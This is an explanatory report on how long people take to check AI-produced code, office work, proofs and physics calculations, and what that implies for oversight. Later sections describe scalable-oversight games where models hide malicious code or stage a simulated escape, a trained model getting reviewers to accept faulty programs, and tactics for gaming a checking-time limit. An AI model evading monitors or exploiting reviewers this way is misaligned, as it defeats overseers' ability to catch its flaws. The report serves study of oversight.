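Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which another developer reviews before merging. METR is an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. Its *Research Update* (2025) compared tests with manual review as ways of judging such changes. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. In 38% of its attempts, the code passed the tests the human developer wrote for the same task. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

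They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make each one mergeable. For the four that passed the tests, the estimate was 26 minutes, a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had spent on the tasks. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, most had formatting or documentation problems, and one had an error in its core function that the tests did not catch.

The staff estimated how long these repairs would take by comparing each attempt with the human version, but nobody made the repairs. METR calls the estimates very rough, and they did not come from the people who knew the projects best.

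METR (2026) improved on this by asking four maintainers, the developers who decide what enters a project, to review 296 AI-written pull requests without being told who had written them. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that their projects had already merged. The maintainers also recorded how long each review took, but METR published no results on this.

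A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The published horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 50 minutes when success was judged by automatic tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers' decisions. Both figures are unstable because most of the tasks are similar in length, but the gap is large enough to show how much a figure in human minutes can depend on the definition of success. The agents had only one attempt each, while human developers normally revise their work after a review.

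### What developers did with their time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct observation of people checking AI output at work. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

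The researchers labelled what the developers were doing in screen recordings, to a resolution of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up. Those 11 minutes could explain only part of the 19-minute increase. But testing and debugging had a separate label, so the 9% probably leaves out some of the time developers spent testing AI-written code.

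The 9% comes from 84 hours of usable recordings, and the 19% from the developers' own reports of how long each task took. Becker and colleagues excluded recordings whose length differed from the reported time by more than 20%. This makes the labels more reliable, but the remaining recordings can't be used to estimate how often people misreported their time.

The developers were far worse at estimating the effect of AI than at recording individual tasks. After the study, they believed that AI had shortened their work by 20%, when it had actually made it longer.

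METR's (2026) follow-up on tools from late 2025 ran into new problems with measuring time. It estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, but both uncertainty ranges include no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the true benefit was probably larger. Some also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. If a developer supervises three agents at once, neither the hours worked nor the time spent checking can be assigned to a single task.

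### Records of code review

Websites such as GitHub record when developers open, discuss and merge pull requests, so researchers can study thousands of reviews without having developers keep diaries. The 2026 studies disagree about how agents' pull requests compare with human ones. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests merged faster and attracted more comments, but the differences were negligible. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that agents' pull requests merged several times faster and attracted less discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

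Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Agarwal and colleagues found that independent review was more common for agents' code than for human code if the developer who started the agent counted as a reviewer, but less common if that developer counted as the author. They found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human code.

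*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) seems to show the opposite trend. It follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Pull requests stayed about the same size, and approval of human code in the same projects fell, so reviewers probably did not become more lenient in general. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports a similar rise in approvals, but from the same number of reviewers and reviews, so it does not independently confirm the finding. Both trends could be real if more pull requests are getting a review while each review is becoming less thorough.

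Over the same period, the reviews took 3.5 times as long to arrive. *Habituation at the Gate* attributes this delay to pull requests waiting in a queue while reviewers spent less time inspecting them. If so, counting the delay as checking time would wrongly suggest that reviewers had become much more careful. The fall in comments supports this explanation, but reviewers would also comment less if they had learned that an agent's code is usually sound.

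The largest set of company records comes from Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which covers 22,000 developers. Faros sells software for monitoring engineering teams, so it has a commercial interest in the problems it describes. The report compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, median review time was about five times as long, and 31% more pull requests merged with no review. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* adds that average review time only doubled, which suggests that quick reviews slowed down far more than long ones. Records like these usually measure the interval between two events, including nights and weekends, so a fivefold increase doesn't mean reviewers did five times as much work.

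Unlike the GitHub studies, Faros AI also counted later problems, and reported that bugs per pull request rose by 28.7% and production incidents per pull request by 242.7%. The average pull request also grew by 51%, so bugs per changed line may have fallen by about 15%, while incidents per changed line more than doubled. This per-line comparison is rough because each figure averages changes across different teams. The data also don't establish that AI caused the incidents, since two years separate some of the quarters and much else may have changed.

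### Reviewing and redoing office work

The best record of time for office work is a by-product of a benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025), which collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other professionals in the same occupation ranked the AI and human results without knowing which was which. For the 220 public tasks, monitoring software logged an average of 109 minutes the first time an expert graded a task. The experts who supplied the tasks estimated from experience how long each took to do. Their estimates, which other experts checked, averaged 404 minutes.

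Patwardhan and colleagues used these times to work out whether it pays to try a model first. A professional asks the model, reviews the result and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. If w is the share of comparisons the model wins, then

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons and took about 5 minutes. With 109 minutes for review and a 61% chance that a person must redo the work in 404 minutes, the expected total is 5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 11% less than doing the work unaided, although the model alone was 90 times as fast as a person. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5%, the total is about 464 minutes, which is longer than doing the work unaided. Trying a model first saves time only if its win rate is above about 28%.

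As models improve, reviewing takes up a larger share of the total time. It accounts for 30% with GPT-5, but would account for 56% with a model that was equally fast and won 80% of comparisons.

The break-even win rate depends heavily on the estimated time for the human work, and the paper gives a second average for the same 220 tasks, 9.49 hours instead of 6.7. With the longer time, the method would break even at a win rate of about 20%. The 109-minute grading time is more reliable but measures a slightly different activity. The graders ranked at least two results and wrote justifications, which may take longer than checking one result. However, they didn't have to take responsibility for the work or find every error in it.

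The formula also assumes that the reviewer always recognises a bad result. Graders agreed only 71% of the time, and other experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic if used. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of such mistakes. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reuses the tasks with recorded times for experts working with AI. These times are more realistic for the whole job because they include prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting, but they don't separate out the time spent checking.

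### Two hours of "workslop"

A much more widely reported figure relies entirely on workers' memories. In August and September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 American desk workers about "workslop", their word for poor AI-generated work that colleagues pass on. Fortune (2025) reports that 40% had received some in the past month and said they spent just under two hours dealing with each instance. The researchers calculated a cost of $186 a month per person, and over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000, from these times and the workers' stated salaries.

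BetterUp describes the $186 as a cost "per employee", but the two sums agree only if it applies just to the 40% who received workslop. Averaged over all employees, it is about $75. In February 2026, one of the researchers said in AB magazine that the two hours were only about 20 minutes more than people would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI. If so, AI added about a sixth of the time, and the extra cost to the company of 10,000 employees would be nearer $1.5 million.

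Even the 20-minute figure relies on respondents guessing that AI produced the document and comparing it with an imagined version made without AI. Developers in the METR trial misjudged a similar comparison by 39 percentage points, although they had just done the work themselves. The survey is reasonable evidence that many people receive work they consider poor and blame AI for it, but its time estimates deserve little weight.

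### Good output or careless checking

Even an accurate measure of review time can't show whether output needed little checking or was just checked very little. Suppose a team reviews 100 changes a month, approves every sound one and catches some of the faulty ones. A year later its reviews take half as long, either because the changes need less checking or because the team checks them less thoroughly.

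| | Minutes per review | Faulty changes submitted | Rejected | Approved by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Second year, better code | 15 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Second year, careless review | 15 | 20 | 6 | 14 |

The review time, the number of rejections and the 94% approval rate are the same in both versions of the second year. Only the faults that reached users differ. The rising approvals in *Habituation at the Gate* fit either version, because the paper has no count of later faults.

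Less time spent checking may mean that the checking was careless. In a November 2026 survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents' code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts carelessly when the reliability of the model that wrote them was overstated. The reviewer saved time but let wrong figures through.

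*Counting the Bandages* recommends reporting how much repair time per missed defect would cancel out the time saved. In the careless version above, the team saves 25 hours a month but approves six more faulty changes. If each of those takes more than about four hours to fix later, the team loses time overall.

Counts of errors found later are incomplete too. A bug may take months to appear, heavy use exposes more bugs than light use, and a team that reviews carelessly may also keep poor records of what breaks. A second person can find errors sooner by rechecking a random sample of approved work, as in the second review of translations. Errors that both reviewers miss still go uncounted, and a team can estimate how common they are only by planting errors of its own.

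## Cases from mathematics and physics, where checking is the main cost

In 2026, AI systems began producing proofs and calculations in mathematics and theoretical physics much faster than specialists could read them. Someone still has to find out which ones are right, even though this work should be easier to check than translations or code, because a proof is either valid or not and a well-posed calculation has one right answer.

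### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more, mostly to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions.

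In all, OpenAI withdrew or changed 17 manuscripts, or about 2%, within three days. This is a poor estimate of how many contain mistakes, because it depends on how many people had looked and where they looked. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The sign error was found within a day, but many mathematicians were looking at the release. One referee alone might have needed weeks to find it, or missed it.

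A referee who spent a week on each of the 722 manuscripts would need about 14 years. A group of professional mathematicians that campaigns against AI in the field objected that nobody had asked for the work and called the mass release a show of power.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts in the release came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The three withdrawn manuscripts had none.

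### When the answer key is wrong

In physics, the errors have sometimes been in the human solutions. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), specialists supplied 50 unpublished research calculations, each with a known final answer. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less without AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at a total cost of $116.

The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in each case Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

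*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists audited six existing sets of physics questions and classified 308 apparent model errors. They attributed 194 to ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers, 95 to grading, and only 19 to the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key listed the same value as √6P/18.

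For four of the six sets, the auditors checked only questions on which every attempt by the model GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. They therefore couldn't find wrong answers that matched a wrong key. They checked the other two sets regardless of how the model had done, and found defects in 30 of 50 questions in one and 21 of 56 in the other. They left 14 questions in the second set unchecked, partly because they lacked experts in the right subfields.

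Errors in the key matter more as models improve. Let a be the model's true accuracy and e the share of reference answers that are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, and the model never makes the same mistake as the key, its score is a(1 − e). With one reference answer in ten wrong:

| True accuracy | Score against the key | Apparent errors in which the model was right |
|---|---|---|
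| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 70% | 63% | 19% |
| 90% | 81% | 47% |
| 98% | 88% | 83% |

When the weakest model's answer differs from the answer key, the model is nearly always wrong, whereas a mismatch with the strongest model usually means the key is wrong.

Measures of discrimination effort have this problem too, because someone has to decide which judgements are correct. Suppose a perfect reviewer checks the strongest model's work. Of the answers marked as flawed in the key, 83% are actually right, so the reviewer accepts them and appears to have a false acceptance rate of 83%. The reviewer also agrees with the key only 90% of the time. If the criterion is 95% accuracy, this reviewer would appear to need infinite time, while a reviewer who made all the same errors as the key would pass easily.

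Rechecking only the answers on which the model and the key disagree reduces the effect of errors in the key, and takes much less work than rechecking everything. It still leaves the model's score slightly too high, because nobody rechecks the answers on which they agree, and some of those may be wrong. A specialist could estimate how many by reworking a random sample of those problems without seeing either answer.

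### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person working full time about 24 years to read at ten seconds a line. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

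They could do this because Lean can check a proof without a human reader. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. In *We have proof automation now*, the engineer Adam Langley (2026) makes the same point about software, writing that once the statement is right, in theory only the existence of the proof matters. Writing such proofs used to be the obstacle. Langley recalls that the engineers who verified the seL4 operating system spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and building it.

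*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker, nanoda, accepted the full proof in 28 minutes on a large computer. Another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

Several checkers were necessary because the kernel is itself software and can have bugs. De Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very good at finding these bugs, and he had to publish two reports on them in August 2026. A proof could in principle exploit such a bug, although Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has seen no AI agent try this without being asked. Breitner supervised the creation of con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent.

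Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, so one company's AI helped to produce both the Riemann proof and one of its checkers. This would be worrying if con-leche were the only evidence, but Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, and checkers written by other people in other programming languages also accepted Alpöge's proof. For a false proof to pass, a fault would have to affect all of these checkers in the same way.

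The length of a formal proof doesn't reliably show how hard the theorem was. A few days later Alpöge's proof had a 76,000-line formal version, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also reports checking by computer. By contrast, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, describes a Lean project that confirmed the Riemann hypothesis only up to a height of 10^8. The project took 240 million lines and 240,000 hours of processor time, though nobody had doubted the result.

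### What people still have to check

The computer confirms that the code proves a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement means what the author says it means. The Xena post gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. A natural way to write the theorem in Lean also allows zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

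That mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, since its proof can pass every check. According to the same post, the code for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result. In one case, the paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the Lean theorem is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved the main result.

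For the Riemann hypothesis, this part was unusually easy. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so Alpöge could not have adjusted the wording to suit the proof. The two-line definition states that every zero of the zeta function has real part one half, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement.

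The remaining check was whether the proof relied on added axioms. An author can add an axiom to Lean, and one that is contradictory or strong enough makes anything provable. Sutherland found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

Other statements take much longer to read. The Xena post describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, and the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups in those lines. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that it has been proved. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, but not against ones that would make it too easy. If the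 code defined one family of groups so broadly that it included every simple group, the proof would be valid but would not establish the classification.

Certification also doesn't provide understanding. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), a German news report from the day after the certification, says that nobody had yet understood the proof.

### The Yang–Mills committee

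In late October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The written version was 1,147 pages long, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). OpenAI gave the material to five physicists and mathematicians chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. There was also a Lean proof, but certifying it took weeks instead of a day.

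The main difference was in the theorem's statement. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can check whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Mathlib had no agreed two-line definition for them to use. In early November, they were still comparing OpenAI's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They concluded that OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They then wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

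The committee also had to judge whether OpenAI had given credit fairly, which no proof checker tests, and decided that it had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that critics had already accused OpenAI of misconduct over credit for other mathematical results that August.

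The committee's most disputed decision was to withhold the proof during the review. Douglas and colleagues argue that the problems they found justify a short delay, so that readers receive a proof with an account of what it establishes. The Riemann case suggests a drawback to withholding a proof, because dozens of people could check that one at once after its release, while only five could examine this one. The committee accepts that a group shouldn't set the policy it applies. On 25 November it released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed.

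None of these checks has a recorded total of working hours. "Within a day" and "several weeks" are elapsed times, and the Riemann figure excludes the years volunteers had already spent building and vetting Mathlib. The comparison still shows that a long proof with an agreed statement can be quicker to certify than a proof for which experts must first work out the statement.

### Papers that nobody rushes to check

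These cases are weak evidence of how well or how quickly people check routine AI-generated mathematics. Famous problems attract both volunteers with powerful computers and committees led by Nobel laureates, while an ordinary paper gets a few busy referees.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules to protect its referees' time. Its program committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the experimental rules, nobody may submit more than five papers. Every submission is public, carries its authors' names, and needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and referees may both use AI.

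Despite the cap, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences. The video may help more than the cap, because it moves some of the work to the authors. A referee can watch an explanation in minutes, and someone who can't explain a proof has probably not checked it carefully. But an author may sincerely explain a proof that contains a sign error. The rule could also turn away correct work, since a computer can certify a proof before anyone can explain it.

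### Work without an exact specification

Formal verification replaces reading only where someone can state exactly what the output must satisfy. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that even within mathematics, a hasty effort to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

In physics, much of the work comes before there is anything exact to check. Chandra and colleagues point out that their test begins only after physicists have constructed a theory, chosen a worthwhile question and turned it into a calculation. They also found it harder to devise problems with verifiable answers in some areas of physics than in others.

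Most other work has even less to check against. A programmer can state precisely that a program must never crash, and a computer may be able to prove this, but the program could still do something its users don't want. Nobody has a formal definition of a fair summary, a good translation of a novel or sound legal advice, so a person still has to read the work to check it.

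## What longer checking times imply for human oversight

When a person has to read the work, the number of reviewers an organisation needs depends on checking time. Suppose a company's AI system produces 1,000 outputs a day and each takes 30 minutes to check. Checking them all takes 500 hours, which requires about 63 reviewers each working eight hours without a break. If checking time doubles, the company needs 125 reviewers, and if the number of outputs also doubles, it needs 250.

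### Checking a sample

A company that can't hire that many people may check only a sample. Suppose it audits a random 5% of its outputs, 1% of outputs are flawed, and reviewers catch half of the flaws they see. The chance that a given output is flawed and that a reviewer sees it and catches the flaw is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 4,000. The chance of catching at least one flaw in 1,000 outputs is therefore

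1 − (1 − 0.00025)^1000 ≈ 22%

| Change to the example | Reviewer hours a day | Chance of catching any flaw | Average flaws reaching users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 22% | 9.75 |
| Checking time doubles, same staff | 25 | 12% | 9.9 |
| Reviewers catch every flaw they see | 25 | 39% | 9.5 |
| Company audits 10% | 50 | 39% | 9.5 |
| Company audits everything | 500 | 99% | 5 |
| Company audits everything, reviewers catch 90% | 500 | over 99.9% | 1 |
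| Only 0.1% of outputs are flawed | 25 | 2.5% | 1 |

Because the three probabilities multiply, doubling any one of them has the same effect. In practice the audited share matters most because it has the most room to grow. It can rise twentyfold, from 5% to 100%, while the share of flaws that reviewers catch can only double, from 50%. With a fixed staff, the audited share depends on how long each check takes. Reviewers could audit twice as many outputs by spending 15 minutes on each instead of 30, but this helps only if they still catch more than a quarter of the flaws in the outputs they audit.

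To stop every flaw, the company has to audit everything, and the catch rate then matters most. Reviewers who catch 99% of flaws would still miss one about every ten days.

A sample audit can reveal a common fault within weeks, but it has only a 2.5% chance (0.05 × 0.5) of stopping a single dangerous output. A clean result is also weak evidence that flaws are rare. If reviewers check 50 outputs in a day and find no flaws, the company can only rule out flaw rates above about 12% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 600 clean audits, or 12 days.

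These figures assume that reviewers have a 50% chance of catching each flaw. If they instead always notice half the kinds of flaw and never notice the rest, checking a larger sample won't reveal the kinds they miss.

### When a check costs more than it is worth

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the scarcity of human checking will limit economic growth more than any scarcity of machine intelligence. Their model compares two costs for each task. The cost to automate is the task's complexity divided by the available computing and knowledge, so it falls as either grows. The other cost is

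cost to verify = wage × feedback time / expertise

Feedback time is how long it takes to learn the true outcome, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. A company automates a task when automation costs less than human labour, and it can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than its budget for checking. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

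Suppose a report takes four hours to check, the reviewer earns $80 an hour, and the company would pay at most $200 for the check. The check would cost $320, so the company can either do without the report or use it unchecked. Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to use such work unchecked, because they keep the profit while other people bear part of the risk. Hiring better experts may not help, since one who works three times as fast but charges four times as much makes each check a third more expensive.

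The model predicts a widening gap between the share of tasks AI can affordably do and the share people can affordably verify. Computing becomes cheaper while human hours don't, and experts' corrections become training data for automating more of their work. Automation also removes the junior jobs where future experts would have learned to recognise mistakes. For this last point, Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to other workers. This is evidence about jobs, from which they infer the loss of checking skill.

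The widening gap follows mostly from the model's assumptions, since Catalini and colleagues don't estimate these formulas from data. Their definitions also help make human verification the bottleneck. Once a computer can perform a check, they reclassify it as execution, so only the checks that still need people count as verification. Feedback time is also different from the checking time recorded in reviewers' logs. For example, a reviewer may read an investment proposal in an hour, but it may take ten years to find out whether the proposal was right.

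Early evidence from software is mixed on the prediction that companies will release more unchecked work. In Faros AI's company records, more code was merged without review as AI use rose, but Agarwal and colleagues found that the unreviewed share of agents' merged code on GitHub was falling.

### When the system is more capable than its overseer

The sampling example kept the catch rate at 50%, but a more capable system might be better at hiding its flaws. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. They give each player an Elo rating, the system used in chess, so that

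Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a particular oversight game rises linearly with general ability, except at the extremes. Below some level a player can't play at all, and above a higher level more general ability doesn't improve its play. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, and had language models play both roles in the four oversight games mentioned earlier in connection with debate.

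In the debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more persuasive. In a game about hiding malicious functions in code, attackers gained more from extra ability than inspectors did. The attackers improved because more of their malicious code worked. When it did work, inspectors found the stronger models' code no harder to catch, so the attackers' larger gain is not evidence that stronger models hide flaws better.

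Engels and colleagues then calculated whether it would help to use a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply.

Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage at the game over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill. Against a Houdini with 400 more points of general ability, the Guard's advantage disappears and it wins 50% of the time. With one intermediate model, the Guard leads by 200 points in each of two contests and wins each 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 58% of the time. Three intermediate models lower this to 52%, because more steps can fail. Chains help only when the task itself favours the overseer. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, a single contest across the same 400-point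 gap in general ability succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of two only 6%.

With a 400-point gap in general ability and the best number of steps, the estimated rates of successful oversight were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden liar), 10.0% for malicious code and 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company. The debate figure is less encouraging than it looks because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

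All the overseers were language models, and the Houdinis misbehaved because their prompts told them to, so the percentages can't be used as catch rates for human reviewers. But they show a risk that planning staff by minutes would leave out. If the catch rate in the sampling example fell from 50% to 10%, the chance of catching at least one flaw in a day would fall from 22% to 5%, even if reviewers spent the same time on each output.

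### Time to do a task and time to check it

AI systems are also taking on longer pieces of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly software, double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

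A tenfold increase in time horizons doesn't imply a tenfold increase in checking time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR calculates horizons from how long experts need to complete the tasks, not how long it takes to check the model's work. A program can check the results of some long tasks in minutes, while a short legal opinion may need a careful reading by another lawyer.

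Only indirect evidence links the time a task takes to the time needed to check the result. In OpenAI's tests of office work, tasks took people an estimated 404 minutes on average, and grading took 109 minutes, or about 27% as long. One pair of averages can't establish whether that proportion holds for longer tasks. If it did, the result of a 27-hour task would take about seven hours to check, and after another year of growth in task length, checking would take about 73 hours.

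OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence from the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed without human intervention 46% of tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would have taken four to eight, compared with 23% and 13% in March. Longer tasks need human attention more often, but tasks of a given length need it less often as models improve. These two effects could largely cancel out. The figures don't measure how long people spent overseeing the agents, and a researcher who didn't intervene may not have checked the work.

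### Why horizons are becoming harder to measure

Kinniment and colleagues also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is that there are too few long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Adding long tasks takes a lot of specialist time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. People who evaluate models therefore have too little expert time for the work, much as reviewers do.

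The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

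Equal increases in human time also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. There is no reason to expect difficulty to rise more evenly with checking time.

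Work without an automatic check is harder still to measure, because people have to score every attempt. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one such task, in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, although newer models came "borderline above the bar". Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the acceleration it measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily verify answers. AI may therefore be improving fastest at the work that needs the least human checking.

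In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) goes further and argues that horizons projected from benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work. At an 80% success rate, the projections are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. This doesn't directly contradict METR's measurements, because Naam used projections based on a broader index of capabilities. If the real horizons are that short, reviewers will mostly get many short pieces of work rather than a few very long ones.

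### Checking time as a warning sign or a release threshold

Checking time is useful to track because it is concrete and available early. A company can time its reviewers this week, while a hidden bug may take months to cause trouble. If checking time rises, the company must hire more people, check less or release less.

A stricter policy would require the company to hold back a new system until it had enough reviewer hours to check the system's work. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, similarly treats any shortfall in oversight capacity as a "hard deployment blocker". However, its first formula can't identify a shortfall. The formula requires the overseer's entropy to be at least as large as the information shared between the overseer and the agent's behaviour. Shared information can never exceed the entropy of either side, so every overseer passes.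 Comparing the hours needed with the hours available is cruder, but it can reveal a shortfall.

A threshold on checking time gives the developer a reason to lower the measured time, and the easiest ways to do that don't improve the work. Neat headings, a confident summary and a list of passed tests can lead a reviewer to stop sooner. A developer could also split one large change into ten small ones that each look harmless and take five minutes to approve, so nobody examines how they work together.

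Training that rewards a hurried judge's approval can unintentionally have the same effect. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, people accepted many more faulty programs from the trained model, but checking time barely changed, so the model would still have passed a limit on checking time.

A limit on checking time can also block good work. A correct 50-page analysis takes longer to check than a wrong one-page answer, and a model that makes fewer obvious mistakes may leave reviewers with only the ones that are hard to find. Dividing checking time by the length of the output helps a little, but it rewards padding.

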